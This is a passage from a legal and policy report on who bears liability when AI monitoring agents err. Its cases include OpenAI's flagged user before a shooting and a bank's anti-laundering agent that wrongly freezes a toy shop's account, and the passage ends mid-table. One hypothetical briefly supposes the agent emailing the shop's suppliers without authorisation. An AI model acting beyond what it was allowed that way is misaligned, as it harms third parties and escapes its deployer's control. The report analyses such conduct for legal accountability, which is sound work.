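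OpenAI told the court that it has no such "special duty to warn". The comparison with a therapist is strained in some ways. A therapist treats a limited number of patients, meets them face to face and is trained to assess them. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and knows most of them only through text, much of it fiction, jokes or anger.

But the difference is smaller for a conversation OpenAI's trained staff have already read and discussed. In a Florida lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder to make that argument about an account its own employees had considered reporting.

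Even if the court treats OpenAI like a therapist, the plaintiffs face a problem, because California courts and legislators have narrowed Tarasoff to threats against people whom the therapist can reasonably identify. In a 1980 case, a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he did. The California Supreme Court found that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not named or described a particular child. The published accounts of Van Rootselaar's flagged conversations mention gun violence but no particular victim.

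If British Columbia's law applies instead, the outcome is no clearer. Canada's Supreme Court said in 1999 that lawyers and doctors may break confidentiality to prevent clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. A school's pupils could count as a group, but the decision allows a warning without requiring one.

The plaintiffs also have to prove that a warning would have prevented the attack. The ban came eight months earlier, so they need evidence that the police would have taken her weapons or got her treatment, and that the effect would have lasted until February.

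Under existing law, the claim that OpenAI should have warned someone is more likely to fail than succeed. There is a good argument for extending the law slightly, so that a company must tell the police once its trained reviewers have concluded that a user probably intends serious violence. Companies would not have to read more conversations. OpenAI's current policy is already roughly equivalent, since the company refers imminent and credible threats even when no target is named. A wider duty would be dangerous. If 10,000 users a year describe shootings in detail and five of them later commit one, a company that could be sued for not reporting any of those five will report all 10,000.

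### Why it can pay not to look

Even a narrow duty has the unwelcome side effect of increasing the legal exposure of companies that monitor. OpenAI is in this position because it scanned conversations. If it hadn't, there would have been no flag, no internal debate and no employees recommending a call to the police, and the plaintiffs would have had much less to cite.

Suppose two companies each run a chatbot, and ten users of each chatbot are planning attacks. One company monitors its users, flags eight of the ten, reports six to the police and wrongly dismisses two. The other doesn't monitor. The table shows how many of the ten attackers could lead to successful claims against each company under three possible rules.

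| What the company is liable for | Company that monitors | Company that does not look |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers it knew about and failed to report | 2 | 0 |
| Dangers that reasonable monitoring would have led it to report | 2 | 8 |
| Nothing, provided it acted in good faith | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the company that gave police the chance to stop six attacks is worse off than the one that helped with none. The second rule rewards monitoring but effectively forces every company to read its users' private conversations. The third rule removes the penalty for monitoring but gives companies no legal reason to start doing it.

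In 1995, a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for defamatory posts because it screened its message boards. A rival, CompuServe, had won a similar case in 1991 because it did not review what people posted. Together, the rulings gave companies a reason to stop moderating. Congress responded in part with Section 230(c)(2), which protects a service that restricts objectionable material.

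Section 230 protects decisions to remove material well but does little for decisions about warnings. Section 230(c)(2) covers actions that restrict access to material, so it would protect OpenAI's decision to ban Van Rootselaar, but nobody is suing over the ban. It doesn't cover the decision not to call the police. Section 230(c)(1) is broader, because courts have held since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a service isn't liable for a user's defamatory post even after learning about it. Services therefore don't risk liability by looking for such posts, but they also have much less reason to look. However, an appeals court held in 2016 that (c)(1) did not block a claim that a modelling website had failed to warn its users about two rapists. The provision also fits poorly with text that a chatbot generates itself, because it protects services from liability for what other people write.

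US law requires companies to report child abuse material they know about but doesn't require them to search for it, so a company can lawfully keep its reports low by not looking. According to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, Apple made 267 reports in 2023, while Facebook made more than 17 million. These figures don't show that Apple was avoiding knowledge, because it doesn't run a comparable social network and encrypts much of what its customers store, but a company that was doing so could lawfully report as few cases.

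In the EU, platforms that host users' content are normally immune from liability for it as long as they don't know it is illegal, or remove it quickly once they do. Under Article 7 of the DSA, they don't lose this immunity solely because they voluntarily look for illegal content, provided they do so diligently and in good faith. A marketplace that scans all its listings for fraud therefore keeps its immunity for the scams it misses. But if the scan finds a scam and the marketplace leaves it up, the marketplace knows about that listing and can be liable for it.

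Article 18 of the DSA also requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. If it does, and OpenAI's debate over Van Rootselaar had taken place under EU law, the question would have been whether the information raised a suspicion, which is a lower threshold than credible and imminent planning. The law would then be clearer about what reviewers have to do, but a company could still avoid the question by having no reviewers.

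Monitoring agents make it harder to say what a company knows. Suppose an agent reads a conversation, writes "this user is probably planning to attack a school" and then closes the case because of a badly chosen threshold, so no employee sees the sentence. If the company uses the agent to find planned attacks and lets it close cases, the agent's clear findings should count as the company's knowledge, but a low score among millions should not. Counting only what employees know would let a company protect itself by removing human review, and counting every output would mean the company "knows" thousands of false alarms.

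US evidence law offers a useful model for reducing the legal risk of being honest. Plaintiffs generally can't use improvements a company makes after an accident to prove that it was negligent before. OpenAI can therefore lower its threshold for police referrals without giving the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs proof that the old one was careless. No similar rule protects a reviewer's written recommendation to call the police, and there probably shouldn't be one, since British Columbia's case depends on such recommendations. But without that protection, a company's lawyers may well conclude that reviewers should discuss similar accounts by telephone to avoid creating a written record.

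## How liability is divided among developer, deployer and insurer

When a claim gets past the immunities and the problems of proof, someone has to pay. Suppose a bank uses an agent built on another company's language model to look for money laundering. A toy shop's takings triple in December, as they do every year. The agent wrongly flags the rise as laundering and freezes the shop's account for ten days. The shop can't pay its suppliers, runs out of stock before Christmas and loses €20,000 in profit. The bank never gave the agent the previous years' figures, and the developer knew from its own tests that the model overreacts to sudden increases.

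The shop may not know whose model the agent uses, so it will probably sue the bank. The bank may then try to recover the money from the developer or from an insurer. Each dispute has its own rules, so the company that pays the shop may not bear the final cost.

### Negligence and the price of a human check

To win in negligence, the shop must show that the bank owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable loss. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

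$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the harm.

Suppose a human check costs €0.50 per flag and each wrong flag costs the customer €100. The check is then worth making whenever more than 0.5% of flags are wrong. At an error rate of 2%, the expected harm is €2 per flag, so the bank should pay for the check. At 0.2%, it is only €0.20, and the bank may skip the check.

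This assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch 31%, as Beck and colleagues' participants did with errors that required understanding the rules, a check prevents €0.62 of harm when 2% of flags are wrong. If 1.5% are wrong, it prevents less than €0.50, and the bank could argue that its reviewers are too ineffective to be worth paying. A court could answer that training reviewers is also a precaution. The simple calculation also ignores the harm reviewers do when they release a real launderer's money.

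An average loss of €100 can also mislead, since the toy shop lost €20,000. Even if only 0.2% of freezes on similar business accounts are wrong, the expected harm is €40 per freeze, 80 times the cost of a check. A bank that can identify business accounts should therefore have a person check those freezes, even if checking every flag would be wasteful.

The formula also doesn't determine who should bear the remaining harm. If the bank reasonably skips the check on a million flags and 0.2% are wrong, it saves €500,000 and 2,000 customers lose a total of €200,000. Under strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, the bank would make the same decision about checks but would have to compensate those customers. The table assumes that a check catches every mistake.

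| Share of flags that are wrong | Cheaper choice | Who pays under negligence | Who pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Check, at €0.50 per flag | The bank, €0.50 | The bank, €0.50 |
| 0.2% | No check, at €0.20 of harm per flag | Customers, €0.20 | The bank, €0.20 |

Negligence may also fail to discourage people from doing too much of a risky activity, as Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents*. A bank that doubles the number of accounts it screens will wrongly freeze about twice as many, but owes nothing extra if it handles each flag with reasonable care. Herbosch also notes that the Hand formula limits what courts can demand of deployers, which can give deployers too little reason to act responsibly.

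### Is the developer at fault too?

The shop would find it hard to sue the developer in negligence because it lost only money and never dealt with the developer. American and English courts often refuse to compensate pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or damage to property, unless the two sides had a contract or a similarly close relationship.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, addressed developers' liability for unintended harm in a non-binding statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026). According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The developer of a narrow tool may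 owe one if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that users would struggle to detect. A firm that sells an anti-laundering agent is therefore more exposed to liability than the firm whose general model it uses.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce, which also considers it "highly likely" that "a developer and/or deployer" would be liable for harm an AI causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The "and/or" leaves open how liability is divided between them. The exception for unforeseeable acts wouldn't help the bank much, because Herbosch explains that negligence requires only the general category of harm to be foreseeable, and a wrongful freeze is the most obvious mistake an anti-laundering agent can make.

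What each company knew should affect how they share the loss. As Reed and colleagues point out, developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while users know the use but perhaps not the weaknesses. If the developer had warned the bank about sudden increases, the bank would bear most of the blame. Because the developer kept its test results to itself, the bank has a good argument that the developer should share the cost, although the bank should have tested the agent on its own customers' accounts.

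If the shop ignored the bank's request for invoices for five of the ten days, a court could also reduce its damages for contributory negligence. Under English law this is only a partial defence, so it can't defeat the whole claim.

### Proving that carelessness caused the freeze

Even a careful bank wrongly freezes some accounts, so the shop must show that better care would have prevented this freeze. Suppose a careful bank would have wrongly frozen 10 accounts per 1,000, and this bank's carelessness raised the number to 18. For each of the 18 shops, the chance that carelessness caused the freeze is 8 in 18, or 44%. Civil courts in the US and England normally require more than 50%, so on these figures alone all 18 shops would lose. If carelessness had raised the number to 25, the chance would be 60%, and all 25 shops would win full compensation, including the 10 whose accounts a careful bank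 would have frozen anyway.

Some courts avoid this all-or-nothing result in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. The same approach would give each of the 18 shops 44% of its loss. Herbosch sees benefits in extending it to AI, since victims of AI errors face much the same problem as patients who might not have recovered even with proper care.

The toy shop may not need the new approach if the bank kept a full record. An expert could rerun the case with the previous years' figures added and see whether the agent still froze the account. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce expects such simulations to help, and that English courts can draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep the evidence. Without that power, a bank could protect itself by keeping no logs.

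Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 (section 1714.46 of the Civil Code) has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the bank could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent would mistake Christmas transactions for money laundering. That argument relies indirectly on the agent's autonomy, but it would probably fail because wrongful freezes in general are foreseeable.

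A defendant in California may also argue the comparative fault of any other "person or entity". A jury could assign 70% of the fault to the bank and 30% to the developer, but presumably none to the agent, because it is neither a person nor an entity.

### Treating the agent as an employee

If a bank analyst had carelessly frozen the account, the shop would not have to prove that the bank's managers did anything wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them well.

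English law does not apply this rule to AI. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that an AI isn't a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. An employer can still be liable when an employee misuses AI. But if no employee did anything wrong, the shop must show that the bank itself was at fault in how it chose, tested or supervised the agent. A bank that replaces its analysts with software may therefore face less liability for the same mistake.

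That is a good reason to want an equivalent rule for algorithms, and the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed one. A company would be liable for algorithms it controls and benefits from, much as it is for its employees. Herbosch considers talk of vicarious liability for AI misplaced, and the analogy does leave courts without an obvious test for when a software decision counts as negligent. They could ask whether the freeze would have been negligent if an analyst had ordered it on the same evidence.

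English law sometimes reaches a similar result through non-delegable duties, which a party can't escape by giving the work to someone else. The taskforce's example is a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists this among the points the taskforce expanded after consulting the public. Courts have mostly recognised non-delegable duties where people's physical safety is at stake, so the toy shop probably can't rely on one.

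Employers generally aren't liable when an employee leaves the job to pursue something of their own, which lawyers call a "frolic". Yao applies the idea to agents that drift from their task without checking with anyone. The bank's agent didn't drift when it froze the toy shop's account, because the bank deployed it to freeze suspicious accounts. If it had also emailed the shop's suppliers to warn them about a money launderer, the bank might say it had never authorised the emails. If a human employee had sent them, the shop could at least sue that employee. It can't sue an agent, so Yao also looks to product liability, which can make the developer liable.

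### When the agent makes a promise

Agency law mainly decides when one person (the agent) can bind another (the principal) by acting for them, for instance by making a contract. An AI agent isn't a legal agent, because it isn't a person, but the same disputes arise about what its user authorised.

Agency law matters only if the agent negotiates, because freezing an account is not a contract. Suppose the shop complains and the bank's agent offers €5,000 to settle. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law on automated contracting that makes an automated system's user responsible for its transactions, unless the other side knew or should have known that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under that rule, the shop could probably enforce an offer of €5,000 but not one of €5 million.

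In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling, and the tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. It found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement and someone who reasonably relied on it. The toy shop could make the same claim if the agent said the shop's money would be available on Friday and the shop ordered stock as a result.

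### Product liability and the loss it leaves out

In theory, US product liability law can hold a developer liable without proof of carelessness, but in practice it often doesn't. A manufacturing defect, such as a faulty sensor, leads to strict liability, but courts generally judge a design defect by what would have been reasonable. Herbosch explains that an AI's ordinary errors usually count as design problems. He suggests treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it. The toy shop would still lose its claim, because US product liability doesn't cover pure economic loss.

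The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally excludes software that isn't part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, plans to review that limit.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, even when customers use it through the cloud, and its developer as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

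Under the new rules, a bank that develops an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer. If a defective model makes the agent defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the bank or the model's developer. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes that person, and national law can't cap the amount.

But the directive compensates only certain kinds of damage:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
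|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the product itself and property used only for work |
| Loss or corruption of data | Yes, unless the data are used for professional purposes |
| Sales lost because of a frozen account | No |
| Damage to reputation alone | No |
| Discrimination or invasion of privacy alone | No |

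The directive therefore doesn't cover the toy shop's lost profit or any harm to its reputation. If the shop is a company, it can't claim at all, because only natural persons have that right. Lost income counts only when it results from damage that the directive covers. If the freeze gave the owner depression, she could in principle claim for treatment and for earnings she lost because of the illness, but not for sales the shop lost because of the freeze.

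Missed dangers can lead to much stronger claims. Suppose a platform's agent ignores an explicit threat and the user then stabs his former girlfriend. The directive covers injuries like hers, and a court must take into account whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The attacker's role doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. She would still have to prove that the agent was defective and caused her injuries, and the platform might argue that it provides a service, which the directive doesn't cover as such. A scam victim who lost only money would be in the same position as the toy shop.

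The directive thus gives companies a financial reason to avoid missing violence, but hardly any to avoid wrongly freezing an account. That ranking of harms is defensible. But if a company responds by flagging more readily, more people will suffer losses that the directive excludes, and they will have to rely on other laws, which it leaves in place.

### Does AI need new liability rules?

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault under national law. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The toy shop might then have won even with a 44% chance of causation, unless the bank rebutted the presumption. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Ashurst's *Digital Economy Soundbite*,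 written a year later, describes it as "scrapped". The separate laws of 27 countries still govern claims about fault.

Herbosch argues that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, should be refined rather than replaced. Courts have long dealt with complicated products, experts who make mistakes and patients whose illness might have killed them anyway. The taskforce is also confident that English courts can extend existing rules by analogy. On this view, much of the demand for special rules arises because people exaggerate how unpredictable AI is.

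Herbosch cites a proposal for a larger change, which would treat AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. People who use explosives have long been liable for damage under this category, even without proof of carelessness. The shop would not have to argue over the bank's precautions, but a frozen bank account fits poorly in a category built around physical danger. Legal personhood for the agent would help the shop no more than it would help the phone seller. Mukherjee and Chang reject personhood and, like Herbosch, would keep existing doctrines.

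Herbosch also favours strict liability for developers, so the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. He makes exceptions when a deployer knowingly accepted the risk, or when much of the benefit goes to people other than the companies involved. He prefers negligence liability for deployers, with a standard that rises with their knowledge and can come close to strict liability.

The exceptions would cover most cases involving monitoring agents. A bank is an informed professional buyer, and stopping laundering mostly benefits the victims of the underlying crimes. If developers had to pay for every wrong freeze and got nothing for stopping crime, they might build agents that let more laundering through. But the argument for making the developer pay is much stronger when it hides a known weakness, as in the toy shop's case, because the bank didn't knowingly accept the risk.

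There is also a strong case for making banks compensate businesses for provable losses from wrongful freezes, whether or not the bank was at fault. The bank chooses the threshold for freezing an account, can measure the error rate and can spread the cost across its customers, while a business can do almost nothing to avoid a freeze. The main risk is that banks would freeze too few accounts. A daily limit on compensation would reduce that risk, but a business whose account was frozen in its busiest week would recover only part of its loss.

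### How contracts move the cost

The taskforce expects contracts to decide most liability questions between companies in an AI supply chain. Contract law also gives the toy shop its most direct claim, because the shop can demand that the bank carry out payments as agreed. But the account terms probably let the bank delay payments it finds suspicious and may exclude lost profits. Courts usually give businesses less protection against unfair terms than they give consumers.

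Three kinds of contract term matter most between the bank and the developer. A warranty is a promise about the product, such as a maximum error rate. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. A liability cap limits what one side can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year.

Suppose a bad update makes the agent freeze the accounts of 1,000 shops, each of which loses €20,000. The bank owes them €20 million, and a court holds the developer responsible for 60% of the loss. The table shows how invented but plausible terms would divide the bill.

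| Terms | Developer pays | Bank pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap and no insurance | €12 million | €8 million | Nothing |
| Developer indemnifies the bank in full | €20 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Developer's liability capped at €2 million | €2 million | €18 million | Nothing |
| Same cap, and the bank's insurer pays up to €10 million after the first €1 million | €2 million | €8 million | €10 million |
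| Same cap and policy, but the policy excludes AI | €2 million | €18 million | Nothing |

The shops receive the same amount in every row, provided the bank can afford it, but the rows differ in who has a reason to prevent the next bad update. At a 60% share, the developer owes €12,000 of the €20,000 per shop and reaches its €2 million cap after 167 shops. It owes nothing more for freezing the other 833, though it would still have unhappy customers.

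A small company in the middle of the chain can be in a worse position. Suppose a software firm adapts the model and sells the finished agent to the bank with a €10 million indemnity, but can recover only €2 million from the model's developer. A&O Shearman calls this the "squeezed middle". If the firm has only €3 million of its own, it can pay the bank at most €5 million, and the bank has to cover the rest of the loss.

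### Insurance and its AI exclusions

Insurance lets a company pay a predictable premium instead of risking a large, unexpected bill. The policy that applies depends on the kind of mistake. General liability policies mostly cover injury and damage to property, so one might apply if an agent missed a violent threat. A wrongly frozen account is more likely to come under professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services. Many policies don't mention AI, which can lead to disputes about whether they cover decisions that no employee made.

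Some insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, which would remove almost any use of AI from the coverage of several kinds of professional and management liability insurance. A bank with that exclusion in its policy might have to pay the toy shops entirely from its own funds.

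Insurers have good reason to be nervous, because many of their customers may rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks, and each has a 1% chance per year of a €10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or €100 million, and will rarely get more than 20. If all the banks use one model and fail together, the average yearly cost is still €100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing €10 billion, which could bankrupt it.

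In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla also began selling specialist insurance, through the Lloyd's market in London, against losses from AI that performs worse than expected. This suits a bank whose agent gets worse after an update, but it may not help when an agent makes mistakes at the expected rate. A mistake affecting a toy shop could therefore fall outside the cover if it was among the expected 0.2%.

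Herbosch suggests mandatory insurance to spread the harm from AI among the people who benefit from it. For wrongful freezes, a small charge on every bank account could fund quick payments to the affected shops without a lawsuit. But if every bank paid the same amount, a careless bank would save nothing by improving its agent. Premiums would have to rise with each bank's wrongful freezes, and the insurer would need to count them itself, because a bank that pays more for every mistake it reports has a reason to report fewer.

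## What regulators demand of platforms, banks and public bodies

The toy shop can sue only after it has lost money, and it may never find out what the bank knew about its agent. A regulator can demand that information before any customer complains. It can also order the bank to change the agent or switch it off, and fine the bank even if no victim comes forward. The kind of duty the law imposes determines what the regulator has to prove.

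### Duties to achieve an outcome and duties to take care

Suppose one law forbids marketplaces from closing an honest seller's account, while another requires them to take reasonable care not to. The first imposes a duty to achieve an outcome, so a marketplace breaks it by closing an honest seller's account, whether an employee, a filter or an agent made the decision. The second imposes a duty of care, so the regulator must also show that a careful marketplace would have acted differently.

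An agent's autonomy matters more under the second law, because whether the platform took enough care depends on what it could foresee and control. The platform can argue that it tested the agent, wrote sensible instructions and couldn't have known that the agent would mistake cheap repaired phones for a scam. The regulator wouldn't have to answer this argument under the first law, but under the second it might reply, with good reason, that a careful platform would have tested the agent on honest sellers with unusual prices.

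Outcome duties are less strict in practice than they sound. If a bank's agent wrongly freezes 0.2% of a million accounts, the bank breaks an absolute rule 2,000 times, however careful it is, but no regulator would impose 2,000 fines. Reed and colleagues explain that when a company has followed a regulator's published guidance, the regulator often requires it only to correct the failure. They call the resulting standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but not absolute.

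### Four sets of rules written for human decisions

Reed and colleagues, who work at Queen Mary University of London with funding from Microsoft, examined how well four sets of rules work for autonomous AI. They use "user" for what this report calls the deployer, and "deployer" for a company that adapts a model for others.

| Rules | Main kind of duty | What the rules assume | Where an agent causes trouble |
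|---|---|---|---|
| Online content (UK Online Safety Act and the EU's DSA) | Care | Platforms can foresee how their services might spread harmful content | Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do |
| Data protection | Outcome | A company decides why and how it uses personal data, and can prove that it complied | The agent makes some of those decisions and can't reliably explain them |
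| UK financial services | Outcome, for firms and for named managers | Managers understand and control the work they answer for | The developer may know about weaknesses that the managers don't |
| EU AI Act | Fixed procedures and standards | Legislators can predict which procedures will prevent harm | An agent can pass every check and still cause a harm nobody predicted |

Data protection law gives companies the least room to blame an agent. Reed and colleagues argue that a company that lets an agent choose how to use personal data has itself decided how to use the data, so it is responsible for the agent's choices. They report that French, British, Italian and Greek authorities took this view of Clearview AI, whose software had collected more than three billion images of faces. Reed and colleagues therefore conclude that a company must set technical limits on what its agent can do, as well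 as review the agent's decisions afterwards. However, the EU Court of Justice held in December 2023 that authorities may fine a company under the GDPR only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The company's managers need not have known about the breach.

The "outcome" label fits UK financial regulation only partly. One of the main principles of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British banks treat their customers, requires a firm to take "reasonable care" to organise its affairs with adequate risk management. A bank whose agent goes wrong can therefore argue about what it could have foreseen more often than Reed and colleagues' classification suggests.

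The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and content that harms children. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, found in its first-year review that many platforms had not clearly identified who was responsible for their risk assessments. The Act is also written for content that users supply. When X's chatbot Grok generated illegal images, Ofcom could investigate how X handled the risk of people seeing them on the platform, but not how the standalone Grok service made them.

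All four sets of rules assume that companies understand the risks of their technology, that people make the decisions, and that those people can explain them. Reed and colleagues propose changes to address each assumption. To improve companies' understanding, regulators could make them demand information from their suppliers. FCA outsourcing rules already require a bank to ensure that its supplier discloses developments that may materially affect the work, and gives the bank, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. A contract with these terms would have given the toy shop's bank a better chance of learning that the model overreacts to sudden increases.

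Regulators could also supervise suppliers directly. The UK Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system, and the company must then run tests and assess itself every year. This approach is better suited to outages than to bad decisions, because a model that mistakes Christmas takings for money laundering could ruin a few hundred shops without threatening the financial system.

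Reed and colleagues suggest that, until better measures exist, an agent's decisions should be at least as good as a human's would be in the same situation. That test applies to one case at a time, so it can miss an error that every copy of an agent shares. Reed and colleagues treat shared errors as a separate, systemic risk, and warn that moderation agents at different companies could be wrong in the same way about which speech to protect.

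Because agents' explanations of their own actions are unreliable, Reed and colleagues also want supervisors to monitor agents while they run, with access to live logs and perhaps the power to suspend them. They accept that only other AI systems could do this at scale. Those systems would need testing too, since they could make the same mistakes as the agents.

### What money-laundering rules require of a bank

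British banks must monitor their customers' payments whether or not they use AI. Throughout the relationship, a bank has to check that a customer's transactions fit what it knows about the customer and their business. It must also look closely at unusually large or complex payments and at patterns with no apparent purpose. The toy shop's agent could not do this properly without the previous years' figures.

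An employee who suspects laundering, or has reasonable grounds to, must report it to the bank's nominated officer, who decides whether to inform the National Crime Agency. The duty to monitor is mostly a duty to take care. Under the money-laundering regulations, the FCA may not fine a bank that took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence, even if it failed to stop a launderer.

Banks have been penalised even when their software contributed to the failure. In December 2021, NatWest was fined £264.8 million after pleading guilty to monitoring failures. A gold dealer in Bradford had deposited about £365 million, most of it in cash, and the bank's automated system had recorded some of the cash as cheques, which are less suspicious. That same month, the Financial Conduct Authority fined HSBC £63.9 million, partly because the bank had not properly tested and updated the thresholds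 in its monitoring software.

Both penalties were for weaknesses that let dangers through. A bank has much less reason to fear a fine of that size for freezing too many accounts, so these rules encourage it to set its agent to flag more readily.

The FCA has not written separate rules for AI agents. In July 2026, it said it relies on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on the senior managers regime. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* summarises a review for the FCA that sets out expectations for firms using AI against financial crime. These firms should be able to show that the AI improves detection or disruption and stays effective as threats change. They should also keep meaningful human control where decisions affect fairness, accountability or harm to customers.

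EU law will become more specific in July 2027, when a new anti-money-laundering regulation will allow banks to use AI in these decisions but require meaningful human intervention before a bank refuses or ends a customer relationship. Customers will be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, but these rights will not cover suspicious activity reports. An agent therefore could not close the toy shop's account on its own. It is less clear whether it could freeze the account for ten days, because the regulation does not list temporary freezes among the decisions that require human intervention.

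### The named manager and the Mills Review

Shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine on a bank, and no individual at NatWest faced charges. The senior managers regime, which has applied to British banks since 2016, makes individuals accountable too. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities, and one of them must be responsible for the bank's defences against financial crime. A regulator can fine or ban a senior manager if it proves that the bank broke a rule in her area and that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

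Regulators can use the regime to hold managers accountable for failures in a supplier's technology. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not done enough to ensure the supplier was ready. At the toy shop's bank, a regulator could similarly ask whether the responsible manager requested the developer's test results and tried the agent on seasonal businesses.

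It helps to decide in advance which senior manager is responsible, because the heads of technology and financial crime might each assume the other is. Grant Thornton's *Mills Review* expects most senior managers to have some duty to oversee AI and advises firms to include that duty in the managers' statements of responsibilities.

Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, considered whether the regime can cope with more autonomous systems. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, received 140 written submissions. He describes five roles that a person can have:

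1. An operator uses AI as a tool.
2. A collaborator plans and acts together with it.
3. In the "consultant" arrangement, the AI recommends and the person decides.
4. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared.
5. An observer watches the results while the AI acts within agreed limits.

Mills finds that the senior managers regime works well in the first three roles. In the other two, models that are opaque or whose behaviour drifts could make it hard for the regulator to identify who was responsible, or for that person to exercise real control. No firm asked him to change the regime, but respondents wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps.

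Mills expects the most trouble when people only observe an agent, as they do with a monitoring agent. The accountability gap is probably narrower than he suggests, though, because somebody decided to let the agent freeze accounts without approval. The regulator can ask that person what tests she required and what error rate she accepted. She has a better excuse if the developer later changed the model without telling the bank. Even then, if freezes doubled, the regulator can ask why nobody noticed.

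Mills also makes a good argument for keeping individual accountability. Companies racing to adopt AI may treat fines as one more cost, but a manager who could lose her job would find it harder to dismiss the penalty that way.

The review makes recommendations to the FCA's board and does not change any rules. One is that the FCA should use AI itself to find patterns across firms. Mills warns that banks with similar models could all withdraw services from the same kinds of customer. If five banks each turned away toy shops in December, none of them would see the whole pattern, but a regulator with data from all five could. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expected the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year.

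### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on earlier cases to select childcare benefit applications for checking. The model scored each application, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but the system gave them no reasons for the scores. Parents who had made small mistakes, or none, had to repay whole years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros.

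According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that it had not discriminated because no human had chosen to discriminate and the results came from a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority replied that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it, and a parliamentary inquiry agreed. Reed and colleagues cite an opinion on later compensation legislation for this exchange, not a ruling against the tax authority, so it is uncertain how formally anyone raised the defence. Rejecting the defence is consistent with the data protection authority's 2020 finding that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. The defence was weak in any case, because somebody had chosen to give the model the applicants' nationality.

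Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, though his party came first in the election two months later. The state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, and the total cost has run into billions. The data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million. For a public body, the fine mattered far less than the political consequences and the compensation, because it only moved public money from one part of the state to another.

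Stricter control of the model would not have prevented the whole scandal. The model affected which families came under suspicion, but officials had also stopped benefits for groups of families without it, including more than 200 who used the same childminding agency. People had also decided how harshly to treat suspected families. The demands for full repayment came from a strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court accepted until 2019.

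### Which monitoring counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which appear in a list of uses.

| Monitoring use | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| A public body decides whether to grant, reduce or reclaim a benefit | Yes |
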